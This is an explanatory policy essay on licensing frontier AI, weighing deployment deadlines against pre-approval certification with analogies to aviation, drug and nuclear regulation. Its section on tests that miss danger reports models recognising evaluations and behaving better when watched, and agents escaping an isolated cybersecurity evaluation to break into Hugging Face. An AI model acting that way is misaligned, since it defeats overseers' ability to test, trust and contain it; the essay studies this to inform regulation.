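# Deployment deadlines and pre-approval review in licences for frontier AI development

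## What a frontier AI licence would permit, and the two timing rules

A licence is government permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The government can attach conditions to it or withdraw it. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and campaign groups have proposed licences for companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Several American bills define these models by the amount of computation used to train them. The FRONTIER Act, which reached the House of Representatives in summer 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later substantial modifications, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

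A frontier AI licence could carry two conditions about time, one that can hasten deployment and one that can delay it. A deployment deadline requires the holder to put a model into use by a set date or lose the licence. Pre-operation certification bars the holder from running or releasing a system until a reviewer formally finds that it meets stated requirements. Both are common in other fields. A mobile operator that wins radio spectrum often has to build a network on it within a few years, and an aircraft maker needs a certificate for a new type of airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it.

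Both timing rules are still design questions for frontier AI in the United States. Congress had not passed a federal AI law as of October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bipartisan frontier safety bills, as described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would require developers to adopt a risk management framework, a much weaker requirement than a licence.

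### Licences and their neighbours

Under a licence, the law forbids an activity until an official approves it, whereas registration only puts a project on record. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, included an example of registration in its 2024 model act (a ready-made bill for legislators to take up), which the blogger thezvi (2024) read section by section in *RTFB*. The developer of a "medium-concern" system, initially one with at least 10^24 operations in its final training run, would file a plan giving the maximum computation, purpose and location of the training. It would then test the system every month and stop training if the system scored 80% on any of certain benchmarks. Only systems above the medium-concern level would need a permit.

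Notification is a duty to report an event or a decision. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, included reporting requirements for next-generation models and computing clusters (Smith, 2024, *Licensing Frontier AI Development*). Developers did not have to wait for approval after reporting. Voluntary certification is more substantive but has no legal force. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, auditors certify companies that ask for it, but a company without the certificate may still train and sell models.

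The fullest bill proposing a true licence is A3356, the New York State Assembly's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (2025). Section 511 prohibits anyone from operating a "high-risk advanced artificial intelligence system" in the state without first obtaining a licence. The secretary of state may refuse one after examining the applicant's ethics, experience, character and general fitness. The bill covers much more than frontier models, since its high-risk category includes credit scoring, vehicle control and psychological profiling for advertising.

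The terms a bill uses do not reliably show whether developers need a licence. Section 510 of the same bill is titled as a duty to register, but a developer fulfils the duty by applying for a licence. In a federal draft of June 2026 known as GAAIA, "licensed" describes the independent verification organisations that large frontier developers would have to retain. A government body would license those organisations (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), and the developers themselves would hold no licence that could lapse.

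### Where in development a licence could apply

Licensing entered the policy literature on frontier models in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), considered it as one way of making developers comply with safety standards, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included a licensing regime in their bipartisan framework that year. Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, then asked which activity the licence should cover. He divided development into acquiring hardware, training the model and deploying it. A government could issue one licence before work begins, with duties that apply at every stage, or issue a separate licence for each stage. It could also license only deployment and review at that point how the developer had trained the model.

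Smith's example is the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre. OpenAI would apply for a second licence to train a model there, and a third to offer the finished model to customers. Smith thought licensing should start before deployment, because a foreign government could steal a model from a badly secured cluster during training.

Later proposals describe the stages in more detail. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated brief from a campaign group, would require a licence for computing clusters, held by cloud providers and data centres operating above 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are. A site running continuously at exactly that speed would need more than three years to reach 10^25 operations, the point at which ControlAI would also require a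 training licence. The compute licence would therefore cover many sites that never train a frontier model. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 act ties the hardware permit to a specific collection of machines, so an owner who substantially added to them would have to apply again.

ControlAI would ask for a plan to manage risks at the training stage, including a way to shut the system down. The 2024 act would require the applicant to specify the most capable system it intends to produce and explain why that would be safe. New York's bill requires a licence to develop autonomous weapons systems, but it requires one for other high-risk systems only to operate them.

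Smith's scheme has no separate category for internal deployment, when only the developer uses the model, but it should. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of a developer that keeps a powerful model in-house to make money on the financial markets, and point out that developers are trying to automate much of AI research with their own models. Neither activity involves a customer, so a law that applies only from the first sale would not cover them.

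Most of the proposals cover external deployment. The Center for AI Policy (2025) narrowed its second model act to a deployment permit, which developers would obtain after independent auditors had confirmed their safeguards against catastrophe. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a now-defunct federal bill of December 2024, would have created an office to evaluate models and prohibited the deployment of risky ones, according to its entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation (2024). ControlAI adds an application licence, under which companies that build products on a licensed model would declare the purpose and sector.

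Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, differs from other kinds of deployment because it cannot be reversed. Once the weights are public, anyone can download and modify the model, even if the developer's licence is later withdrawn. The 2024 act has a separate permit for possessing a given set of weights. On thezvi's reading, a high-concern model with open weights could hardly meet the act's criteria for deployment, because the developer could no longer trace users, prevent modification or shut the model down. The closest provision in New York's bill is section 518, which makes it a crime to let the source code of a high-risk system spread beyond control without the secretary's written authorisation. The section refers to source code rather than weights, and it is unclear how a court would apply it to a modern language model.

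### Licensing the company or the model

A licence can permit a developer to carry out a class of activities, or it can cover one particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the best-known case for starting with the company. They discuss regulation in general and take no position on licensing, but their reasons also apply to licences.

One reason is that the technical features used to identify dangerous models go out of date. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, relied on a threshold of 10^26 training operations. OpenAI then showed with o1 that reinforcement learning and longer thinking time could sharply improve a model without a much bigger training run. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A company's annual spending changes more slowly and is easier for legislators to follow, so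 Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering developers that spend more than, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that a statute can define a new model. Developers fine-tune existing models, combine them and wrap them in other software, so it is hard to say when an old model becomes a new one. Some dangers also don't come from any particular model. For example, a rival state might steal an algorithmic secret, or a badly vetted employee might sabotage safety systems. They compare the regulation of medicines with that of banks. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as institutions because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. A widely used AI system seems to them more like a bank, because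 its developer keeps updating it and has to keep defending it against attack.

The main weakness, which the two authors concede, is that a spending threshold will miss companies that build dangerous models if dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper ones. Developers might also split their spending among subsidiaries, though courts and banking regulators have long experience of looking through such arrangements. The timing rules face a further difficulty because a certificate is a finding about a particular system in a particular state. Even a regulator that licensed companies would therefore have to assess individual models to certify anything.

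Proposals tend to combine licensing the company with licensing the model. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 act exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training, which is a test of the company, and requires the rest to obtain permits to deploy their systems. The New York State Assembly bill licenses a person or firm, but section 512 requires a company to obtain a supplemental licence for each additional high-risk system it develops. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 proposal comes closest to licensing the model, because a developer would need separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment, and would reapply for each new model or substantial change.

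### Deploy some model, or deploy this model

What a deployment deadline would require depends on whether the licence covers a company or a model. Under a company licence, the developer would have to deploy some frontier model within, say, two years or lose the licence. A developer that already sells one would comply as soon as it received the licence. A newcomer could comply with a model that barely counts as frontier, or perhaps with a slightly altered version of another developer's model, unless the law defined what a new model is. Compliance can therefore show that a company is active in the business, but not whether it is holding back its best system.

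If the condition is attached to a model licence, the developer must deploy that model by the deadline or lose permission to deploy it. This makes token compliance harder, but it also creates a problem for a developer that discovers a serious flaw in month eleven, because it can't substitute an older, safer model. Repairing the flaw may mean getting a new permit, since a rule like the one in the 2024 act would require one if the repair amounted to a substantial change. The new permit would presumably come with a new deadline, which would help the careful developer but would also let a developer that only wanted more time get it by making changes.

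Either version depends on what "deploy" means. New York legislators narrowed the definition in the RAISE Act, which covers frontier developers' safety protocols but does not create a licence. An earlier New York State Senate text defined deploying as using a frontier model or making it foreseeably available to others. The amended Senate text covers only making the model available to a third party, and excludes access whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model. The definition in the *FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, also begins with availability to a third party.

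Under the earlier wording, a developer could meet a deployment deadline by using the model internally. The amended wording would require outside users, and safety testers would not count. This narrower definition makes a deployment deadline much harder to meet but weakens a certification rule, because a developer that needs a certificate only before it "deploys" could run an uncertified model internally indefinitely. A legislature that wanted both rules would probably do better to use two separate terms.

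### Both rules on one timeline

Suppose a developer receives a licence on 1 January 2027 and finishes training a model on 1 October. A reviewer then examines the model for six months and certifies it on 1 April 2028. Under the certification rule, releasing the model before that date would break the law. The deployment deadline sets the latest release date. A developer that misses it loses its licence, even though it has done nothing wrong in the ordinary sense.

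The two rules are compatible so long as the earliest permitted deployment date comes before the latest, which depends largely on when the deadline starts to run. Let T be the months from licence to finished training, R the months of review and L the length of the deadline in months. With T = 9, R = 6 and L = 12, changing when the deadline starts gives very different results.

| The deadline runs from | Last day for release | Time left after certification | Compliance is possible if |
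|---|---|---|---|
| Grant of the licence | 1 January 2028 | None: the date passes three months before the certificate | T + R ≤ L |
| Grant, but the clock stops during review | 1 July 2028 | 3 months | T ≤ L |
| End of training | 1 October 2028 | 6 months | R ≤ L |
| Certification | 1 April 2029 | 12 months | Always |

In the top row, the developer loses its licence while it waits for the regulator. It would have kept the licence only if it had trained faster or the regulator had finished its review sooner. A second round of tests, if the first failed, would add to the delay. If the clock stops during review, the developer no longer bears the risk of official delay, but it still bears the risk of slow training.

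If the deadline runs from the end of training, someone has to decide when training ended. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing in another context, note that developers restart failed runs from earlier checkpoints, put growing effort into training after the main run, and may soon have models that keep learning once in use. A developer under a deadline would have a strong incentive to describe its model as unfinished.

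A deployment deadline that runs from certification has a clear start date and can never conflict with the certification rule, which makes this the easiest combination to defend. But a developer that wants to hold back a model can put off applying for the certificate, and the deadline will never start to run. The design is therefore the safest for an honest developer but the weakest against warehousing, the practice of holding a licence unused to block rivals, to resell it or to wait. A legislature could add a deadline for submitting the model to review, though this would bring back some of the pressure to hurry.

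Separate licences for each stage add another complication. In Smith's example, OpenAI holds a training licence first and applies for a deployment licence later. If the training licence set a deadline for deployment, the holder's rights would depend on a second official decision that might go against it. A date by which training must begin would suit that licence better. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI's proposed federal framework reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites. Such omissions are a serious problem when a licence sets a deadline, because R has no upper limit if the auditors or the tests do not yet exist when training finishes.

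### What licensing proposals contain on duration and non-use

None of the licensing proposals described above contains a deployment deadline, as far as their published provisions and summaries show. These are only a handful of texts, and someone may well have suggested a deadline elsewhere.

New York's bill is the most explicit on duration. Under sections 511, 513 and 515, a licence stays in force until the holder surrenders it or the secretary suspends or revokes it. The bill mentions renewal and renewal fees but sets no term after which a licence must be renewed. Section 515 lists the grounds for revocation: failing to report, violating the article, knowingly letting an uncertified outside system connect to the licensed one, facts that would have justified refusing the licence, and failing to pay or to obey the secretary's demands. Leaving the licence unused is not a ground. Section 514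 also makes licences non-transferable, so the holder cannot sell it, which removes one of the usual motives for holding a licence without using it.

ControlAI's brief describes what an applicant for each of its three licences must show, but does not specify a term, a renewal procedure or a rule on non-use. Smith's article does not address these points. In thezvi's account of the 2024 model act, the only provision about the developer's timing would give applications for a training permit credit for a clear timeframe and schedule, along with a maximum compute budget. That schedule could become a deadline, but thezvi reports no penalty for falling behind it and no expiry date for any of the four permits. The Center for AI Policy's announcement of its 2025 act mentions neither a penalty of this kind nor an expiry date.

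The most likely explanation is that the drafters were worried about models arriving too early. The stage at which they required a licence probably also matters. In New York, "active deployment and usage" triggers the duty to apply for most systems, so the typical applicant already has a working system and a use for it. Non-use becomes a practical problem when a developer can get a licence long before it has anything to deploy, as it could under a training licence or a general licence for the company.

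A New York regulator who later wanted a deployment deadline might not need a new statute, because section 506 would let the department of state issue regulations adding further causes for cancelling or revoking a licence. Failure to deploy could be one of those causes.

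## Certification before operation

The licensing proposals contain no deployment deadline, but each would make a developer wait for official approval at some stage. The argument for this wait assumes that frontier AI could cause harm that nobody can undo or compensate for, that tests can reveal the danger before the model operates, that an outside reviewer will find it more reliably than the developer would alone, and that the delay does less harm than it prevents. If one of these assumptions is false for a particular type of harm, certification won't work well against that harm and a government would need some other tool.

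### Harm that money cannot repair

Governments have often set up safety regulators after a disaster. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the example of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which the United States created after a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also gained its power over new medicines after a disaster. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance (Salvador, *Certified Safe*, 2024). The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

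Regulators can learn from a disaster only if they can still respond to it. Mark and Scher doubt that regulators could respond after losing control of an AI system more capable than people.

Compensation has the same limitation. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that somebody can pay for the harm afterwards, which is impossible if the harm is existential. The problem also arises with harms well short of extinction, because no company can pay damages larger than its assets and insurance. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it too little reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

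An obvious objection is that much of the harm from AI is more ordinary. A developer can correct a biased chatbot or take it offline, and a court can award damages to somebody it has defamed. This is a good reason to keep certification narrow. The first premise supports certification for dangers such as help with biological weapons, the publication of dangerous weights or the loss of control over a model. Salvador's scheme also includes bias requirements for models that the public will use, and these need a further justification.

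Irreversible harm may also be very unlikely. The Common Dreams article cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", but this is one person's judgement and nobody has a way to measure the true figure. Advocates of certification reply that measuring it would usually mean counting accidents, which they want to avoid.

### What aviation, drug and nuclear regulators certify

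The second premise, that tests can reveal the danger in time, comes from fields where regulators have tested products for decades. An aircraft maker that wants to sell a new airliner first takes its proposed design to the FAA. The two sides agree on a certification basis, the list of requirements the aircraft must meet. Most come from federal regulations and are very specific. One requires the power supply to each emergency light to last at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, and Salvador counts 32 for the Airbus A380.

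The maker then plans tests for each requirement and runs them on prototypes, on the ground and in the air. FAA pilots fly some of the tests. If the results satisfy the FAA, it issues a type certificate for the design. The maker needs a separate production certificate to build copies.

Salvador treats the safety record of American commercial aviation as evidence for type certification. When *Certified Safe* appeared in 2024, there had been only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The record is still very good, but pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contribute to it, so it doesn't show how much is due to type certification.

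The FDA decides whether the evidence shows that a drug is safe and effective for a particular use. Most of that evidence comes from giving the drug to people. Since these experiments can themselves cause harm, the FDA controls them as well as the sale of the drug. A company first studies the drug's toxicity in the laboratory and in animals. It then needs permission to begin human trials, which usually start with a small group to find a safe dose and go on to larger groups of patients. The last trials before approval can involve thousands of people. The company submits all the results, and FDA specialists review them within a target period. The trials can take up to a decade in total, and monitoring continues after approval.

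A company can seek approval for a US nuclear reactor under either Part 50 or Part 52 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under Part 50, it first applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a construction permit, which requires only a preliminary safety analysis. It applies for an operating licence later, when it can describe the finished plant. The company can start building before it has settled every detail, but it may spend billions of dollars before it knows whether it will be allowed to run the reactor. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, completed in the 1980s, never operated commercially because of a dispute over evacuation plans.

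Part 52, which the NRC adopted in 1989, moves most of the decision to the beginning. The company obtains a combined licence to build and operate the plant, which lists the required inspections, tests and analyses and the result each must produce. The company may not load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant meets these acceptance criteria. At that stage opponents can get a hearing only on whether it meets them, not on the whole design. The third reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received its combined licence in 2012. The NRC made the final finding in August 2022, and the reactor began commercial operation in July 2023.

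For frontier AI, the older procedure looks like the better model. A combined licence makes sense if the regulator can specify in advance what the finished product must do, but AI developers know much less about a model before training than engineers know about a reactor before construction. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that people often learn what a system can do only after training, or even after deployment. His proposed regime therefore has two decisions, like Part 50. A developer might first need approval for the training run, based on a structured argument that it is acceptably safe, and later for the release. Like Shoreham's owner, the developer could pay for the first stage and then fail the second review.

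### A certification scheme for frontier models

*Certified Safe* is a detailed attempt to adapt the FAA's procedure to AI. Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration, housed in the Department of Energy, that would examine any model a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 operations. The process would have five phases, and the developer would need the regulator's approval to move from one to the next.

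| Phase | Main work | What ends the phase |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The developer discusses its plans informally with the regulator | A report of the planned computation |
| Before training | A board of officials and independent experts checks the developer's forecasts, safety measures and security | A training authorisation |
| Training | The regulator monitors the run while the two sides agree on requirements and tests | The final model, the requirements and the test plan |
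| Showing compliance | The developer carries out the tests and the regulator verifies them | A certificate with conditions for deployment |
| After deployment | The developer repeats tests and reports incidents, and the regulator inspects | Nothing, unless the regulator suspends or revokes the certificate |

The early phases rely mainly on the application for training authorisation, which describes the model's architecture, data and intended use, along with a training schedule, safety measures and the security of every site that will hold the model. It also contains forecasts of what the model will be able to do at several checkpoints, each with a margin of error.

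These forecasts, the most original part of the scheme, determine how strict the safety and security measures must be. A developer that overestimates its model has to pay for precautions it doesn't need, while one that underestimates it risks an interruption. For example, the board could order a pause if a model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through training. The regulator only has to notice when training departs from the forecast, without knowing in advance what the model will become. This is a sensible but incomplete answer to Belfield's problem, because Salvador concedes that the forecasting methods may miss abilities that appear suddenly.

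A developer that misses an agreed training date may have to wait longer for its certificate. This only slightly resembles a deployment deadline, because the developer never loses a licence for being late.

During training, the regulator leads the drafting of a certification basis, the list of requirements the model must meet. Salvador wants each requirement to be specific and testable, and the list to be complete enough that a model meeting it is ready for deployment. These aims conflict because benchmark scores that are easy to check may miss an important danger, while a requirement broad enough to cover it may be impossible to test. Salvador suggests that early versions rely more on general principles, and does not propose a list. The requirements would depend on where the developer will use the model. A model for trusted employees might face fewer rules on bias than a public chatbot, but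 it would still need a certificate, so the scheme covers internal deployment, which many licensing proposals omit.

Once training ends, the developer runs the agreed tests, using methods designed to draw out the model's worst behaviour. If no single test can show whether a requirement is met, the developer submits an argument that breaks the requirement into smaller claims, with evidence for each. The regulator has full access to the model. It repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer which ones, and can add its own private tests.

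If a model fails a requirement, the developer can submit more evidence, change the model or narrow the planned use. Salvador expects many developers to prefer a narrower use, because changing the model means repeating many of the tests. After release, a developer that finds a new security flaw can usually fix it without taking the model offline, provided it notifies the regulator and the two sides check the effect of larger changes. A developer that discovers a flaw in month eleven could therefore repair it without applying for a new certificate.

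Salvador grades the scheme's difficulties as shallow, blurry or deep, and rates five as deep, meaning that the scheme can't succeed without much more work. Developers might secretly use an uncertified model or substitute it for the certified one. Nobody knows how to write a complete list of requirements or how to show reliably that a model meets them. The process might also slow American developers enough to threaten their lead. The fifth difficulty is that the computation threshold goes out of date. Salvador cites a projection that producing the capabilities of a model at the threshold, which cost over $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028 and under $100,000 before 2030. The regulator would have to lower the threshold to catch dangerous models, but raise it to keep its workload manageable.

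The substance of any certificate is its requirements and the proof that they have been met. If a legislature adopted the scheme today, it would have a well-designed procedure, but the standards that the procedure is meant to apply don't exist yet.

### Where the comparison with medicines fails

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) conclude that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI badly if applied simplistically. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA.

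Part of the difficulty is defining the product, since developers keep changing their models after release, as Ball and Ramakrishnan also observe. A regulator that required a full set of tests after every change would never finish testing.

Carpenter and Ezell also point to Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can put a probability on an outcome. A drug trial with thousands of patients gives a reasonable estimate of how often a side effect occurs. When the FAA licenses space launches, it limits the expected number of casualties from certain hazards to 0.0001. No comparable figure exists for the chance that a model will help somebody start an epidemic, because there is no collection of past cases from which to calculate it.

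A third problem is that a model may harm people who do not use it. The side effects of most drugs are confined to the people who take them, so a trial can observe them directly. But if a model helps one user write malicious software, the victims may be people who have never used the model. Testing it on a thousand ordinary users would reveal almost nothing about this danger.

Responsibility is also divided, since one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell the finished product. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing on lessons from other regulated sectors, argues that many risks come from how people apply a system rather than from the underlying model's capabilities. Its examples include British government systems for benefit decisions and police facial recognition. A certificate for the underlying model could not establish that either system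 was fair. The best response is to limit the model's certificate to dangers present in every application, and leave the rest to the regulators of policing, welfare or medicine.

Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval altogether, and they expect some of these problems to shrink as evaluation improves and governments learn from other kinds of AI regulation. Salvador also draws on their account of incentives. A drug company depends on a stream of new products, so it has good reason not to deceive a regulator whose permission it will soon need again. Frontier developers are in a similar position because newer models quickly overtake each one they release. The regulator's standards are also likely to be higher than the company's own, so the company does more testing than it otherwise would. Neither effect depends on a fixed product or a known probability of harm, so an approval system could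 produce useful evidence even if its certificates guaranteed very little.

### Tests that miss the danger

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has made the second premise harder to defend. Researchers have found that frontier models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and that some behave better when they do. *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes 2026 as the year models first outsmarted the people stress-testing them.

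The nearest precedent in another industry is Volkswagen's emissions fraud. The company fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had to build those devices, and an employee eventually told regulators about them. An AI model might behave differently in testing than in use without either the developer or the regulator knowing.

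Suppose that 10% of the models submitted for review are dangerous, that the tests catch 90% of the dangerous ones, and that 95% of safe models pass. About 1.2% of the models that pass will then be dangerous. If models recognise enough of the tests to cut the detection rate to 50%, the figure rises to 5.5%. These numbers are invented, but a lower detection rate always raises the share of dangerous models among those that pass, if the other rates stay the same. The certificate looks the same in both cases, so the public may trust it equally.

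Reviewers can partly address this by making tests resemble real work, retraining a copy of the model to bring out hidden abilities, or studying its internal calculations. All of these methods require much deeper access than an ordinary customer has, which is why Salvador would give the regulator the weights. None of them yet gives a reviewer good grounds to say that a model has no hidden abilities or behaviour.

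Capability measurements are also least reliable for the strongest models, which a licensing system most needs to examine. METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, said in 2026 that its current set of tasks could not reliably measure the strongest models. Evaluators can write harder tasks, but developers may produce a better model before those tasks are ready.

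Harm can also occur before certification is required. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule requiring certification only before release could not have prevented this, because the damage happened during the kind of testing a reviewer would demand. A developer can also lose control of a model during training or internal use.

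Drug regulation already addresses this problem by requiring permission for the trials themselves. Salvador's training authorisation has a similar function, and the scheme would confine dangerous experiments to protected environments. Those environments would also need certification, because in July the agents were supposed to be isolated but were not.

The second premise holds in a weaker form, since certification is better at stopping models that fail its tests than at showing that models that pass are safe. If a model gives detailed help with a weapon during a test, the reviewer has found a real danger and can refuse the certificate, but if it gives no help, the reviewer has learned only that these tests did not obtain any.

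### Whether an outside reviewer does better

The case for an outside reviewer depends on developers' incentives, since developers know their models better than any official does. Salvador cites a report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to rush testing to meet a launch date. Debts and contracts add to the pressure. According to the Common Dreams article, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80% of it. A company with such commitments loses a great deal of money by leaving a finished model unused, even if its own researchers advise it to wait.

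A regulator has no product to launch, and it can compare confidential results from several developers and build up tests that none of them has seen. But it needs people who understand the evidence. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, while a 2020 study that Salvador cites found that only about 5% of people with AI doctorates worked in government. A regulator with too few experts has to rely on the applicant, which can be dangerous. Boeing persuaded the FAA to waive a requirement for the 737 MAX in 2014 and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

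Critics of government review worry as much about its power as about its competence. According to the Cato commentary, the American government imposed export controls on a leading AI company in 2026 with little justification, and it doesn't have to publish its reasons. No agency is clearly responsible for judging whether companies meet their safety commitments, and no standard defines what counts as failing. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, raises a similar concern about a federal framework that the administration had not published by mid-October. Developers could not tell from any published text which models it covered.

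This objection is strong against secret or informal approval, but much weaker against a statute with written criteria, reasons for each decision and a right of appeal. Mark and Scher think that such a system would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, partly because its procedures would protect developers, and that Congress would have to create it. Several of the bipartisan bills before Congress would require evaluations before deployment, according to a summary of Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

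The White House and leading AI companies chose a different reviewer in their voluntary Joint Commitment of September 2026, under which each company sets up internal controls and picks an outside auditor to assess them. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the arrangement because the auditors need no government licence and can adapt as the technology changes. The auditors may well have more expertise than a new agency. But an auditor who disappoints a client can lose the contract, and the auditor only checks the company's controls and has no power to stop a release. The arrangement therefore provides some of the knowledge that the third premise requires, but not much of the independence.

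### China's review before public launch

China has required a form of approval since August 2023, under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. A company must complete a security assessment and a filing if it offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use such systems without offering them to the public there. Although it is called a filing, the procedure works much like a licence. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China examines the application first, and the national office then decides.

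A technical standard published in February 2024 sets out what the company must test. It lists 31 safety risks, including political content, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and inaccurate answers. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and try at least 1,000 of them on the model. The model must answer at least 90% of those acceptably, and must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. The standard limits refusals of legitimate questions to 5%, so that a company cannot pass with a model that refuses everything. Staff must also check samples of the training data. A similar national standard replaced this one in November 2025.

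The Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and the total has continued to rise. The measures set no deadline for the full review, and practitioners generally tell companies to expect it to last several months.

The Chinese system has processed hundreds of services while the country's AI industry kept growing, which answers one practical doubt about certification. It is much weaker evidence that reviewers can detect catastrophic dangers. Most of its tests concern a service's public output, and a model could pass them while being very good at writing malicious software. The duty also begins only at public launch, so a company could train and use a dangerous model internally without triggering it. The system also lets the government judge political content before publication, which is the power Cato fears.

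### What the delay costs

The final premise compares the loss from waiting with the harm avoided. Suppose a model has a probability p of being dangerous, review catches a dangerous model with probability s, and the model would otherwise cause harm H. Review is worthwhile if p × s × H is greater than the loss from the delay. If H is human extinction, this test would justify almost any delay, whether one month or twenty years, even when p is tiny.

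The value of another month of review depends on how much it would raise s. An increase from 50% to 60% may be worth a great deal. But if the model recognises the new tests as easily as the old ones, s hardly changes and the extra month delays deployment for almost no benefit. The fourth premise therefore depends on the second, and better tests would justify a longer review.

While a system awaits certification, patients and researchers go without a useful tool, and companies lose the chance to find weaknesses in their software before attackers do. Salvador takes the risk of losing ground to other countries most seriously, because no lead in frontier AI lasts longer than about a year and foreign developers would not have to wait for an American certificate. Nuclear power is the usual example of approval requirements harming an industry, though Salvador notes that overregulation may not be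 entirely to blame for its decline in the United States.

Belfield expected the burden to be light. Writing in 2024, he assumed that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, once or twice a year, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of the total. Salvador likewise assumed a new generation of models every one to two years. Leading developers now release new models every few months. A six-month review, which would have been an inconvenience under the old schedule, could now outlast a model's time at the frontier. Mark and Scher support approval but see slow administrative procedure as one of its largest obstacles.

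Salvador's remedy is to do more of the work in parallel. The two sides plan the tests while the model is training, and the developer submits each result as soon as it is ready. This shortens R, the months of review after training, without removing any tests. It can't shorten the tests that require a finished model, which are likely to be the most informative.

A regulator could further reduce the harm from delay by approving use in stages, as the FDA does with trials. A developer might first offer the model to a few hundred vetted customers on its own servers, then to a larger group if nothing went wrong. Some of the benefits would arrive early, and the reviewer would see how the model behaves in real work, which the model is less likely to mistake for a test. Staged approval doesn't help with open weights, because even a small release can't be undone.

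## Permission to start compared with power to stop

Even a staged release needs an official's consent before the first customer gets access. Most of the frontier AI bills in Congress would not require that consent, although commentators often call them licensing too. Some would make a developer submit its model to government tests. Others would let the developer release the model without prior approval but give an official the power to stop it.

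An approval rule forbids release until the government approves it. A testing rule forbids release until the developer has taken part in government tests, but does not require the model to pass them. Under a stop-order rule, the developer can release a model whenever it likes unless an official or a judge orders it not to.

| | Approval rule | Testing rule | Stop-order rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act before release | The developer applies and the government decides | The developer submits the model for testing | Nobody |
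| Who must prove what | The developer: that the model meets the requirements | The developer: that it took part | The government: that the model is dangerous enough to stop |
| If the government does nothing | The developer can't release the model | It depends on whether submitting the model is enough | The developer can release the model |

Only the approval rule amounts to pre-operation certification, because under the other two no official has to find that the model meets a standard.

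The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for frontier models. Suppose reviewers examine 100 models and find 5 plainly dangerous and 60 acceptable, but can't reach a conclusion about the other 35. An approval rule would keep both the dangerous and the doubtful models off the market, 40 in all, while a stop-order rule would keep off only the 5 dangerous ones. A testing rule might not keep off any, because a developer complies by taking part in the tests. These numbers are hypothetical, but in practice most of the disagreement would be about the doubtful models.

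Whether government inaction blocks or permits a release also affects what developers want from the regulator. Under an approval rule, an agency without enough experts delays every release, so developers have a reason to support a larger agency budget. Under a stop-order rule, the same shortage leaves developers free to release models as they like. Companies that prefer stop orders to approval may therefore also prefer a weak agency.

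One advantage of stop orders over approval is that the government can draw on evidence from the model's use in the real world. But a stop order prevents harm only if the government discovers the danger, decides to act and gets the developer to comply before the harm occurs, and it comes too late for weights that are already public.

Under a stop-order rule, a developer with a finished model can normally meet a deployment deadline by releasing it, but an order issued a week before the deadline would make compliance illegal. The licence would therefore have to extend the deadline by as long as the order lasted.

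### A federal bill that requires approval

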